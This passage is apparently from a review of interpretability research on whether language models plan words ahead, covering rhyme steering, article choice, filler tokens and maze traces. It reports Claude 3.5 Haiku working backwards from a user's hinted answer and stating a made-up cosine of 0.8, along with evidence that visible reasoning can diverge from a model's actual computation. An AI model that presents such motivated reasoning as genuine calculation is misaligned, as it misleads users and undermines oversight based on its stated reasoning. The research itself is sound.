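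| Feature of an intention | How far the models' states have it | What it would mean for "relativity" |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function: it brings about what it represents | Probably, with doubts about the effect of training | The state makes LLaMA write "relativity" |
| Distance: it can concern something later | Yes, at least ten tokens ahead | The state is active before "theory" |
| Abstraction: it can leave details open | Yes | The state could stand for "some idea of Einstein's" |
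| Planning: it shapes the choice of means | Fairly good evidence from the rhymes | The state makes LLaMA choose "the theory of" |
| Commitment: it settles on one option | Weakest of the five | The state shuts out "gravity" and other endings |

The doubts about directive function come from how the states arose. A heart makes noise as it pumps blood, but only pumping is its function, because evolution kept hearts for that effect. Similarly, the first phase of training may have kept a "relativity" state because it helped predict other people's text, which would make its influence on the model's own writing a side effect. Later training rewards the model's own outputs, so it could keep the state for that influence. Meta released LLaMA 2-7B with and without this later training, so the same state could be directive in one version but not the other.

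Millière and Buckner describe a similar condition that Patrick Butlin places on agency. An agent must be sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Training a model to predict other people's text does not train it to do this.

Williams thinks a model does not commit to one ending, because it keeps several active at once. A person can want to do two incompatible things but does not normally intend both. In the rhyming example, "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were all active before the second line began, and all seemed to influence the words leading up to the rhyme. If the model ran ten times, it might end on "rabbit" in seven runs and on something else in the other three. Williams describes this as biasing the outcome without committing to it.

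Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that people also keep alternatives open. Someone may choose a way of carrying out Plan A partly because it makes switching to Plan B easy. A writer who preferred "relativity" but had "gravity" in reserve would do well to write "The theory of", since either word can follow it.

This weakens Williams's argument but doesn't defeat it. A person changes to Plan B when Plan A runs into trouble or a better option appears. If a random draw produces "gravity" where it might have produced "relativity", the ending has changed although nothing went wrong. A greedy model would not change its ending in this way, so it may come closer to commitment than a model that samples, even if their networks are identical.

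Friedman and Duede argue more broadly that researchers can't identify an internal state by looking at it in isolation. Their example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and a probe might find the same thing whether the lawyer believes it or only accepts it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to see what changes when the evidence or the stakes change. An active "relativity" state could likewise be an intention, a prediction or just a trace of Einstein's name, and researchers would have to vary the situation to find out which.

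### Whose goal it would be

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, takes a middle position, in which the words may serve a real goal that isn't the model's own. People write for a purpose, so a program that predicts their writing well has to estimate what they are trying to do. Andreas claims that models sometimes partially represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's probable writer. These representations influence the next words much as a writer's intentions would.

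To illustrate this, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. One group of authors believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The training data did not include author labels, but by the fifth token of a document, a probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but when Andreas set its initial state to the average for the first group, 89% of the statements it wrote matched that group's beliefs.

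Andreas also cites a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million product reviews. A single neuron distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value made the network write praise or criticism. Both networks were much simpler than LLaMA, and an intention to praise a product is less specific than an intention to reach a particular word.

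If $x$ is the text so far, $w$ the next word and $I$ the writer's possible intention, a model of this kind calculates

$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_I P(I \mid x)\,P(w \mid I, x).$$

Suppose that, after "Einstein's lecture, and", there is a 30% chance that the writer intends to mention relativity. A writer with that intention would choose "theory" as the next word 50% of the time, and other writers would choose it 5% of the time. The model then gives "theory" a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%. If it writes "theory", the chance that the writer intended to mention relativity rises to 0.15 / 0.185, or 81%.

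In a person, the intention comes first and leads to the word. In this example, though, the model was leaning only slightly towards relativity when it wrote "theory", and the intention became definite mostly because it had written that word. As Andreas notes, a model does not start out committed to any set of beliefs, and information about the supposed writer enters the text gradually as the program draws each token.

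This account would partly satisfy Davidson, because a representation of an intention helps to cause "theory", but it wouldn't satisfy Bratman, because the model hasn't settled on anything. It also explains why LLaMA might lead up to "relativity" when nobody asked it to. The narrator of a story about Einstein's lecture has a reason to tell the reader what the lecture was about.

### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

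Suppose researchers suppress "relativity" in LLaMA's activations before it writes anything, and it then stops writing "the theory of". Suppose too that whenever they block one route to "relativity", LLaMA reaches the word by another. Most interpretationists and representationalists would then be more willing to say that LLaMA has an intention. Keshet would not, since LLaMA's states would still mean nothing to LLaMA, but Keshet could have predicted the same results. The disagreement is about what the word "intention" should cover. That may matter for moral responsibility, but it doesn't help explain why LLaMA wrote "theory".

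Interpretationists and representationalists can also agree about every output and still disagree about whether there is an intention behind it. Millière and Buckner recall Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous database. If the database included a suitable reply for every blocked route, the machine would behave as if it were aiming at "relativity", and a strict interpretationist would have to say that it was. A representationalist would deny this, because no state inside the machine stands for the goal. LLaMA is not such a machine, so in practice the two sides differ mainly over how to weigh behaviour against activations.

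The disagreement about commitment leads to different predictions. If LLaMA has committed itself to "relativity", it should return to the subject after an experimenter replaces that word with "music", and should do so more often than it mentions relativity in a similar story where it never had that ending in view. If it only leans towards "relativity", the new word should change the direction of the story.

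Researchers could also test Andreas's account by keeping Einstein's lecture in the prompt but making the narrator a critic who is reviewing the acoustics of the hall. If the goal belongs to the supposed writer, "the theory of" should become much less likely, because the critic has no reason to mention relativity. If the phrase stayed as likely as before, the cause could be a goal of LLaMA's own or a simple association with Einstein's name, and researchers would need a further experiment to tell those two apart.

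## Whether a model represents the answer before writing the words that lead to it

Nobody has suppressed "relativity" inside LLaMA to see whether it stops writing "the theory of", but researchers have run similar experiments on other models. These experiments use words whose choice depends on something later in the text. For example, "an" is right only if the next word starts with a vowel sound, and the words of a rhyming line have to lead to a suitable ending.

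### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word, at some point after the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the later word fit.

In the Einstein sentence, forward planning would mean that a state representing "relativity" was active before LLaMA wrote "theory" and caused it to write "relativity" afterwards. Backward planning would mean that this state also caused LLaMA to write "theory of".

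The example about the capital of Texas meets only the condition for forward planning, because a representation of "Austin" may lead the model to write that name later but probably doesn't affect the choice of "is".

Being able to decode a later word from the activations shows even less, since the activations may contain information that the model never uses to produce that word. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduced an animal. In some models, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the model should have switched to that animal, but this happened less than 10% of the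 time in every model they tested.

The sentences themselves didn't suggest planning either. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but many other animals can be small and curious.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a different definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They suppress a feature that promotes a later word and let the model continue. They count the behavior as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears. This is a demanding test of the feature's influence, but a model could pass it even if the original tokens didn't make the later word more likely.

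The researchers applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while it wrote computer programs. In one program, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. After "sorted(marks" it wrote a comma, and eight tokens later it wrote the "1" that picks out the second item. When the researchers suppressed a feature that promotes "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1".

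A comma gives a reader almost no evidence for "1", so this could be a very clear case of a model writing an unrelated token on the way to a later one. However, the earliest feature found was in the model's first layer, at the word "sorted". The model has done little processing by then, so the feature may just be part of how it represents "sorted". Suppressing it could have disrupted the model's processing of the sorting command without removing any plan.

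### "An accountant" and "there is 1"

Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with "an" and "accountant" tests backward planning more directly. Their full set contained 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose with model size, and among the five models whose features they examined, only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right.

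The researchers found the features using transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's computation as a small number of active features. Switching off the features for the planned noun made the correct article less likely only when that article was "an". In sentences where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

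The "a" cases probably didn't change because "a" is much more common than "an". A model can write "a" by default, and needs to represent the noun in advance only when the default would be wrong. For the same reason, an unusual phrase would be a better test of planning than the Einstein sentence. "Theory" is already a likely word in a story about Einstein, so LLaMA might write it by default even if it can plan.

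The "accountant" features might also have made "an" more likely only because of an overlap like the one between entangled tokens. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features, including some that promote "an". Overlap alone can't explain this case, though it could still play a part in others.

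A more serious objection is that the model may have memorised "an accountant" as a single unit. If so, writing "an" just starts the unit, and the model doesn't need to choose the noun first and then the article that fits it.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which the model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The right continuation is "is 1", and a model is much less likely to have memorised "is 1 dog left" as a unit. The results were similar. Features for "1" were often active before the verb, and switching them off made "is" less likely. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote "is" when the answer was 1, while smaller ones mostly wrote "are".

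The reply shows that models can plan without a memorised phrase, but "theory of relativity" is a fixed phrase, so the objection still applies to LLaMA. Memorisation and planning also may not exclude each other. A state for "relativity" that caused LLaMA to start the phrase would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, however familiar the phrase was. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know whether the state stood for "relativity" or for the whole phrase.

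The small models could do the subtraction but did not use it to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

The researchers also supplied the wrong verb to see whether the models would still give the right number. The small models almost always did. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to fit the verb. After a wrong "is", for example, they tended to write "1". Words therefore affect the answer even in models that can choose words to suit the answer. The result also suggests that the number is not firmly fixed in these models before they write it, since one wrong verb can be enough to change it.

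Results in other languages were mixed. Spanish has two words for "the", and the models often failed to choose "la" when the later noun required it. Switching the planning features off or boosting them had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In a test of only ten sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another changed the measure word to match in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

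Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models choose between "a" and "an" in *What's the Plan?*. The models came from four families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers asked questions with answers such as "an eye", and steered the model towards "heart" before it began to answer. Steering towards a noun like "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common in all 23 models.

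The researchers also tried a version of the counting task on Gemma3 27B. In one question, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, so the answer was 3. When they steered the model towards 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed something about the number as well as the verb.

But that question was unusually favourable. Across all questions with the answer 3, steering changed the number to 1 only 9% of the time. In the opposite direction, steering changed the verb about half the time but never changed the number. A vector that changes only the verb may represent "more than one" rather than a particular answer.

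### Rhymes several words ahead

The preceding text in Huang and colleagues' samples can be much longer than one article or verb. Rhyming couplets allow a test over a longer span, because the model has a whole line to prepare for the last word.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment with "rabbit" and "habit" in detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

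The "rabbit" features that were already active at the line break helped produce "like" as well as the last word. They activated other features that usually come before comparisons, and a comparison is a convenient way to bring a rabbit into a line about hunger. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison too and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

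This meets both conditions. It also resembles the Einstein sentence much more than the choice of an article does, because "like a starving" is an ordinary phrase that gives a reader little reason to expect "rabbit".

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem about moonlight, the original second line ended in "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Verdant" prepares the reader for "green", so the injected word seems to have affected the words before it.

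Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the features in the others, or the model may not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successful cases. The couplet shows that the model can plan this way, but not how often it does.

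In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) repeated the experiment on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one model to describe activations in words and another to turn the description back into activations. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions into activations, and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference.

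The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other lines were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers concede that the edit did not create a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that the original plan may be spread over several tokens, or that another layer may matter more.

### Removing the first line

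Maar and colleagues looked for rhyme planning in their 23 models with a simpler method. To steer from one rhyme to another, they took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick":

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}}\big).$$

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second line normally. In one example, the first line described a house of "sturdy, reddish brick". The model wrote without steering that the house had stood for years, "enduring every trick", but with steering it wrote that the house endured "sun and rain". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering.

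The change from "every" to "sun and" suggests that the model prepared for the rhyme. The researchers measured this with a regeneration test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model write the last word again. The model no longer has a reason to rhyme with "brick", so if it still writes "trick" or "kick" unusually often, the remaining words in the second line must make those endings more likely.

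In every model, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme groups appeared. When they regenerated lines that the model had written under steering, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme had in unsteered lines.

The regeneration test removes the first line, much as Huang and colleagues' experiment with Lily removes Einstein, to check whether the words in between still lead to the expected ending. But Huang and colleagues kept only the texts that reached a listed answer. Maar and colleagues counted all the second lines, including those that failed to rhyme, so their result can't come from keeping only the successes.

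Steering also provides the causal test that the Einstein experiment lacks. Maar and colleagues steered the model toward a different ending and measured the effect on the words leading up to it. Huang and colleagues tested the opposite direction, changing the words to measure their effect on the answer.

Part of the regeneration result could still come from the topic. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and the second line usually stays on that subject. "Light" and "bright" would suit such a line even if the model had not prepared for a rhyme. The steering vector might carry some of the topic too, because it comes from whole lines of verse. The topic probably doesn't explain everything, since "sun and" leads to "rain" as a familiar phrase and not just as a related idea.

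Models given further training to follow instructions generally did better on these tests than versions without it. This fits the idea that training on a model's own responses can favour words that help later. But Hanna and Ameisen found that versions without the instruction training were slightly better at choosing "an".

### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in rhymes. They had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it used the sound at the end of the first line to select a matching word.

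Steering the larger models towards another rhyme made them produce it about 40% of the time and also changed the earlier words. But the new words didn't seem to help the models reach the new rhyme. With the steering still on, a model was as likely to reach it from its original line as from the steered line. With the steering off, the models completed the steered line with the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time. These models planned the rhyme in advance but showed little sign of choosing earlier words to lead to it.

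Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't account for the disagreement. A more likely reason is that Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt. That line still set up a rhyme, which may have hidden any small effect of the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a weak effect could show up in their results. Both findings can be right if the second line makes the rhyme only slightly more likely.

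Hanna and Ameisen found some backward planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They strongly activated features like this one while models continued simple children's stories. In one story, a girl named Mia saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature active, Mia "saw a cat in the night". A feature for "dream" led to phrases such as "a recurring dream".

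This is the closest parallel to "the theory of relativity" in any of these studies. "In the night" is a common phrase, and a state representing its last word made the model write the whole phrase. Word association can therefore supply the words that lead to a later word, while planning for that later word causes the model to write them.

However, even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the steered stories contained the word, stayed coherent and led up to the word with a suitable phrase. Such features were also uncommon in the couplets. The experiment shows that strongly activating a word can make a model write a phrase that leads up to it, but LLaMA's own state for "relativity", if it has one, might be too weak to have this effect.

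Findings also differ on where a model stores the rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, steering worked only at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, generally more accurately in larger models.

They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They copied in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced the activations in every layer at once.

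| Model | Replacing the last word | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on information about the rhyme at the line break. In its early layers, the last word of the first line mattered. Around layer 30, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copied the rhyme from that word to the line break, and the later layers read it from there. The other models continued to get the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. Information about the rhyme was also present at the line break in these models, but they made almost no use of it.

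The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is too large to be chance. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break works on Gemma-3-27B and on Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than either, so size isn't the whole explanation.

Studies of smaller models fit this pattern. When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the couplet about the carrot, it ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" had no effect until the last token. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break usually made the model start the line with that word, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260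 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as limiting how far the Haiku result extends, not refuting it.

### Changing a plan or changing the cue

In most of these models, then, steering works at the word that the next line has to rhyme with, which leaves some doubt about what the steering changes. If researchers add the "pain" vector at "brick", the model may simply continue as if the first line had ended in "pain", and later rhyme with that sound instead. The steering would then have changed the cue for the rhyme, and the model need not have chosen any ending in advance.

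The Einstein sentence could mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose they altered the activations at "Einstein" so that LLaMA treated the name as "Darwin". It might then write "the origin of species" instead of "the theory of relativity". The answer and the words before it would both change, but only because both depend on the name. To show planning, the researchers would have to change the model's representation of "relativity" without changing its representation of Einstein.

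Injecting a particular word avoids much of this problem. "Green" does not rhyme with "grab it". If the injection had only cued a rhyme with "green", the line should have ended in a word like "seen", but it ended in "green" itself. A changed rhyme cue can't easily explain that, so Haiku seems to have been writing toward a particular word.

There is weaker evidence that smaller models represent a particular word in advance. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models between "light" and "night", which rhyme, so a representation of the sound alone would not distinguish them. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhymes. These models may often choose a rhyme sound in advance without choosing a particular word.

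A required sound can still influence words that don't have that sound. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line while the model writes the second. In an otherwise unsteered run on the couplet about the brick house, they replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. This reproduced 89% of the shift from "every trick" towards "sun and rain". In three other couplets, it reproduced between 59% and 93%.

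"Sun" doesn't rhyme with "pain", but it is a good way to begin a phrase that does. Perhaps the model had already activated "rain" when it chose "sun". Or it may have learned a direct link between the required sound and the start of phrases that end in it, without representing "rain". Only the first possibility would meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for the word "rain". Either way, the model wrote "sun" partly because of how the line had to end. Nobody has shown that a model writes "theory" partly because the phrase has to end in "relativity".

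### Working backwards from a hinted answer

Rhymes restrict how a line can end, but they don't answer a question. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a step in its reasoning to suit an answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4.

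The features showed that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the user's hint by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku became less likely to write 0.8.

The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, which is close enough to 0.8 that a reader who checked only the number might have thought Haiku had calculated it. But when the researchers changed the hint, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new answer. They ran the same test on a problem Haiku could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64. Haiku kept giving the correct answer whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

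This is strong evidence for backward planning, because Haiku started with the answer and worked out an intermediate value that would lead to it. Nainani and colleagues would probably put the case in their "can't say" category, because the target was in the prompt and a model may just be responding to a word it has read. That precaution is sensible when the model repeats the word, but 0.8 was not in the prompt, and Haiku could get it from the hint only by working backwards.

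As in the banana game, the model did not have to choose the target itself. Lindsey and colleagues also could not explain why Haiku used the hint, because their method doesn't trace how a model attends to one part of the prompt rather than another.

The 0.8 also differs from "the theory of" in how it leads to the answer. It helps because of its meaning, since 0.8 times 5 is 4, and any other wording of the same number would also work. Huang and colleagues claim that the wording itself can help, even when its meaning doesn't support the answer.

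## Whether text with no content can help a model reach an answer

Researchers call text filler tokens if it stays the same whatever the question is, such as a row of dots, counting numbers, the alphabet or a list of animals. Dots have no meaning that could support an answer, so if a model answers a question correctly after a row of dots but not without them, their meaning can't be the reason. Word association can't be the reason either, because the same dots come before every answer and don't favour, say, 112 over 113.

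### From no benefit to a clear one

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with dots and found no benefit. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), Sachan tried text such as "a b c d e" before the answer to a maths problem, and GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better.

Filler adds no information, but it gives a model more places to compute before it has to answer. A model computes activations at every token, including filler tokens such as dots. The activations at dots that come after a question can depend on the question, and the answer can depend on those activations. A reader of Sachan's post commented that filler should never help, because a fixed text that is meaningless for every task can't provide information about any of them, but this argument doesn't account for the extra computation.

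The extra computation that filler allows has a limit. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result can pass through all the layers again. A filler token such as a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so a result that first appears in layer 40 is available only to later layers. Filler should therefore help more with work that a model can do in parallel, such as looking up two facts, than with long chains in which each step depends on the one before.

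Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that small models can learn to use filler text, and that it works as well as a chain of thought on certain tasks. But the models needed special training on examples of reasoning that splits into parallel parts.

More recent models can use filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. Filler raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, a difference far too large to be chance given the number of problems.

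Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found gains in much smaller models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They inserted spaces, tabs, full stops and similar characters just before the word "Answer:". The smallest model gained most, up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. That figure is the best result among six kinds of filler and many lengths, so some of the gain may be luck. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy usually fell to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give.

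### What happens at the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks examined the internals of two very large models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose questions with a definite intermediate value so they would know what to look for. Each prompt contained five solved examples, then the question, the filler and the word "Answer:", and the model had to reply with only the answer.

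| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54%, 72% | not given |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | A variable defined by way of another variable | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

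(Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations.) DeepSeek V3 gained only a little overall on two-fact addition. The counting numbers changed about 9% of its answers from wrong to right, so they must also have changed a fair number from right to wrong.

Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet helped about equally. On one-fact addition, scores were about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit. This would be expected if the model uses the filler tokens to work on the question, because the computation at each token can draw only on what comes before it.

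The researchers then measured how much attention each position gave to earlier ones. In layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, without filler, the position where the answer begins gave almost 16% of its attention to the question. With 100 dots, it gave 3–4% to the question and 18% to the dots, while the dots attended to the question and to one another. Much of the path from question to answer now ran through the dots, making them a relay like the one Huang and colleagues proposed for ordinary words.

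Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the intermediate values at the dots. For tungsten plus carbon, tungsten's 74 would tend to appear at the early dots, carbon's 6 at later ones, and the sum of 80 in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got a question wrong, usually both atomic numbers were still there but the sum was missing, which means the model had looked up both facts but failed to add them.

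The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses these values. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the atomic number of tungsten plus 93. They then replaced the activations at the 100 dots in one run with those from the other, leaving everything else unchanged. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among all possible next tokens. In 13% of cases the model gave that answer, even though the text still asked the original question.

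The same method worked for values that the model had to calculate from the prompt. The other problem's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th, and the model's answer changed in 35% of cases, usually to one that was wrong for both problems. The dots therefore influence the answer but don't fully determine it, perhaps because the model can still read the question directly.

The location of the values mattered too. With 50 dots and two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the researchers could often read the first number had 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region. Copying the other 41 positions had very little effect. So in DeepSeek V3, the values at the dots contain specific information about the question, and the answer depends on it.

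### Why the kind of filler matters

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) compared 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* and found that the effect of filler depends on which filler is used, the task and the model. If filler only gave a model room to compute, any filler of the same length should work equally well. The table shows accuracy for some of the models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

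| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain far more than any of these, going from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. Much of this gain is probably a selection effect, as in the Einstein experiment. When the researchers told Opus 4.6 to write the numbers itself, it also wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time. They discarded those answers, and the problems that remained may have been the easy ones. Discarding answers also made the effect look larger for Opus 4.5. It wrote out its reasoning about 60% of the time and scored 67% on the rest, but it scored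 57–58% when the researchers supplied the start of the answer so that it couldn't reason first.

Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, was tested with 17 kinds of filler. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples, and raised it when there were ten. Every filler helped the model count the variables in a piece of code, and a list of animals helped much more than the Fibonacci numbers. Copying the early-layer activations from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference.

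Animal names have nothing to do with variables in code, so this comes close to Huang and colleagues' claim that wording can help even when its meaning doesn't. But the same list hurt a related model, Qwen3.5-397B. Its accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to zero after the names of animals or fruits, and it wrote long texts instead of short answers. Filler can apparently change the kind of reply a model gives as well as how much computing it can do.

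One result suggests that filler can help even when it isn't used to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, and adding counting numbers as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then blocked the counting numbers from drawing on anything earlier in the text. This made the numbers' activations the same for every problem, so they couldn't have done any of the multiplication, yet accuracy was still 60.7%. They suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or help by changing where the answer begins.

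That gain is under 4 points, compared with 30 for DeepSeek V3 on the equations, and the patching shows that something more specific happens in DeepSeek V3. But part of the gain in any filler study could be equally unspecific. Text that helps only in this way would be hard to call a means of working out the answer, even if it reliably improves accuracy.

The filler studies show that text can help a model for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning or associations. But extra length probably doesn't explain Huang and colleagues' result, because their paraphrases were about as long as the original words.

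### Learning from solutions to other problems

Irrelevant text, unlike dots, can look like reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to write such text. The models had about 380 million parameters and learned from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The training data gave a trace before each path, a step-by-step record of how a standard search algorithm called A* had explored the maze. A program could check every step of a trace, which nobody can do for reasoning in ordinary English.

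For some models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each training example contained a maze, a trace of the search through a different maze, and the correct path through the original one. After training, these models wrote traces that were never valid for the maze they were given, but in most cases still gave a correct path afterwards.

| What came before the path in training | Correct paths, familiar kind of maze | Correct paths, cave-like mazes | Familiar kind, after reinforcement learning |
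|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.1% | not given |
| The correct trace | 79.9% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
| A trace from another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 99.5% |

Models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and both did far better than models trained without traces. The gap between irrelevant and correct traces was larger with a second set of training mazes, where models trained on irrelevant traces solved 89.1% of new mazes of the same type and those trained on correct traces solved 56.2%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy further, but the irrelevant traces remained invalid every time.

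In another experiment, the researchers varied the fraction of traces they shuffled. Shuffling a small fraction made the models less accurate, but accuracy recovered as the fraction grew. When all the traces were shuffled, the models did as well as they did with correct traces, or better. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces need to be consistent but don't have to be correct. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, similarly suggest that a model may only need its training data to have a consistent pattern it can fit.

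The maze results are better evidence than the Einstein stories for Huang and colleagues' warning about reading chains of thought literally, because the mazes are real problems and the text before the answer is demonstrably about something else. However, the models are tiny and learned from artificial data.

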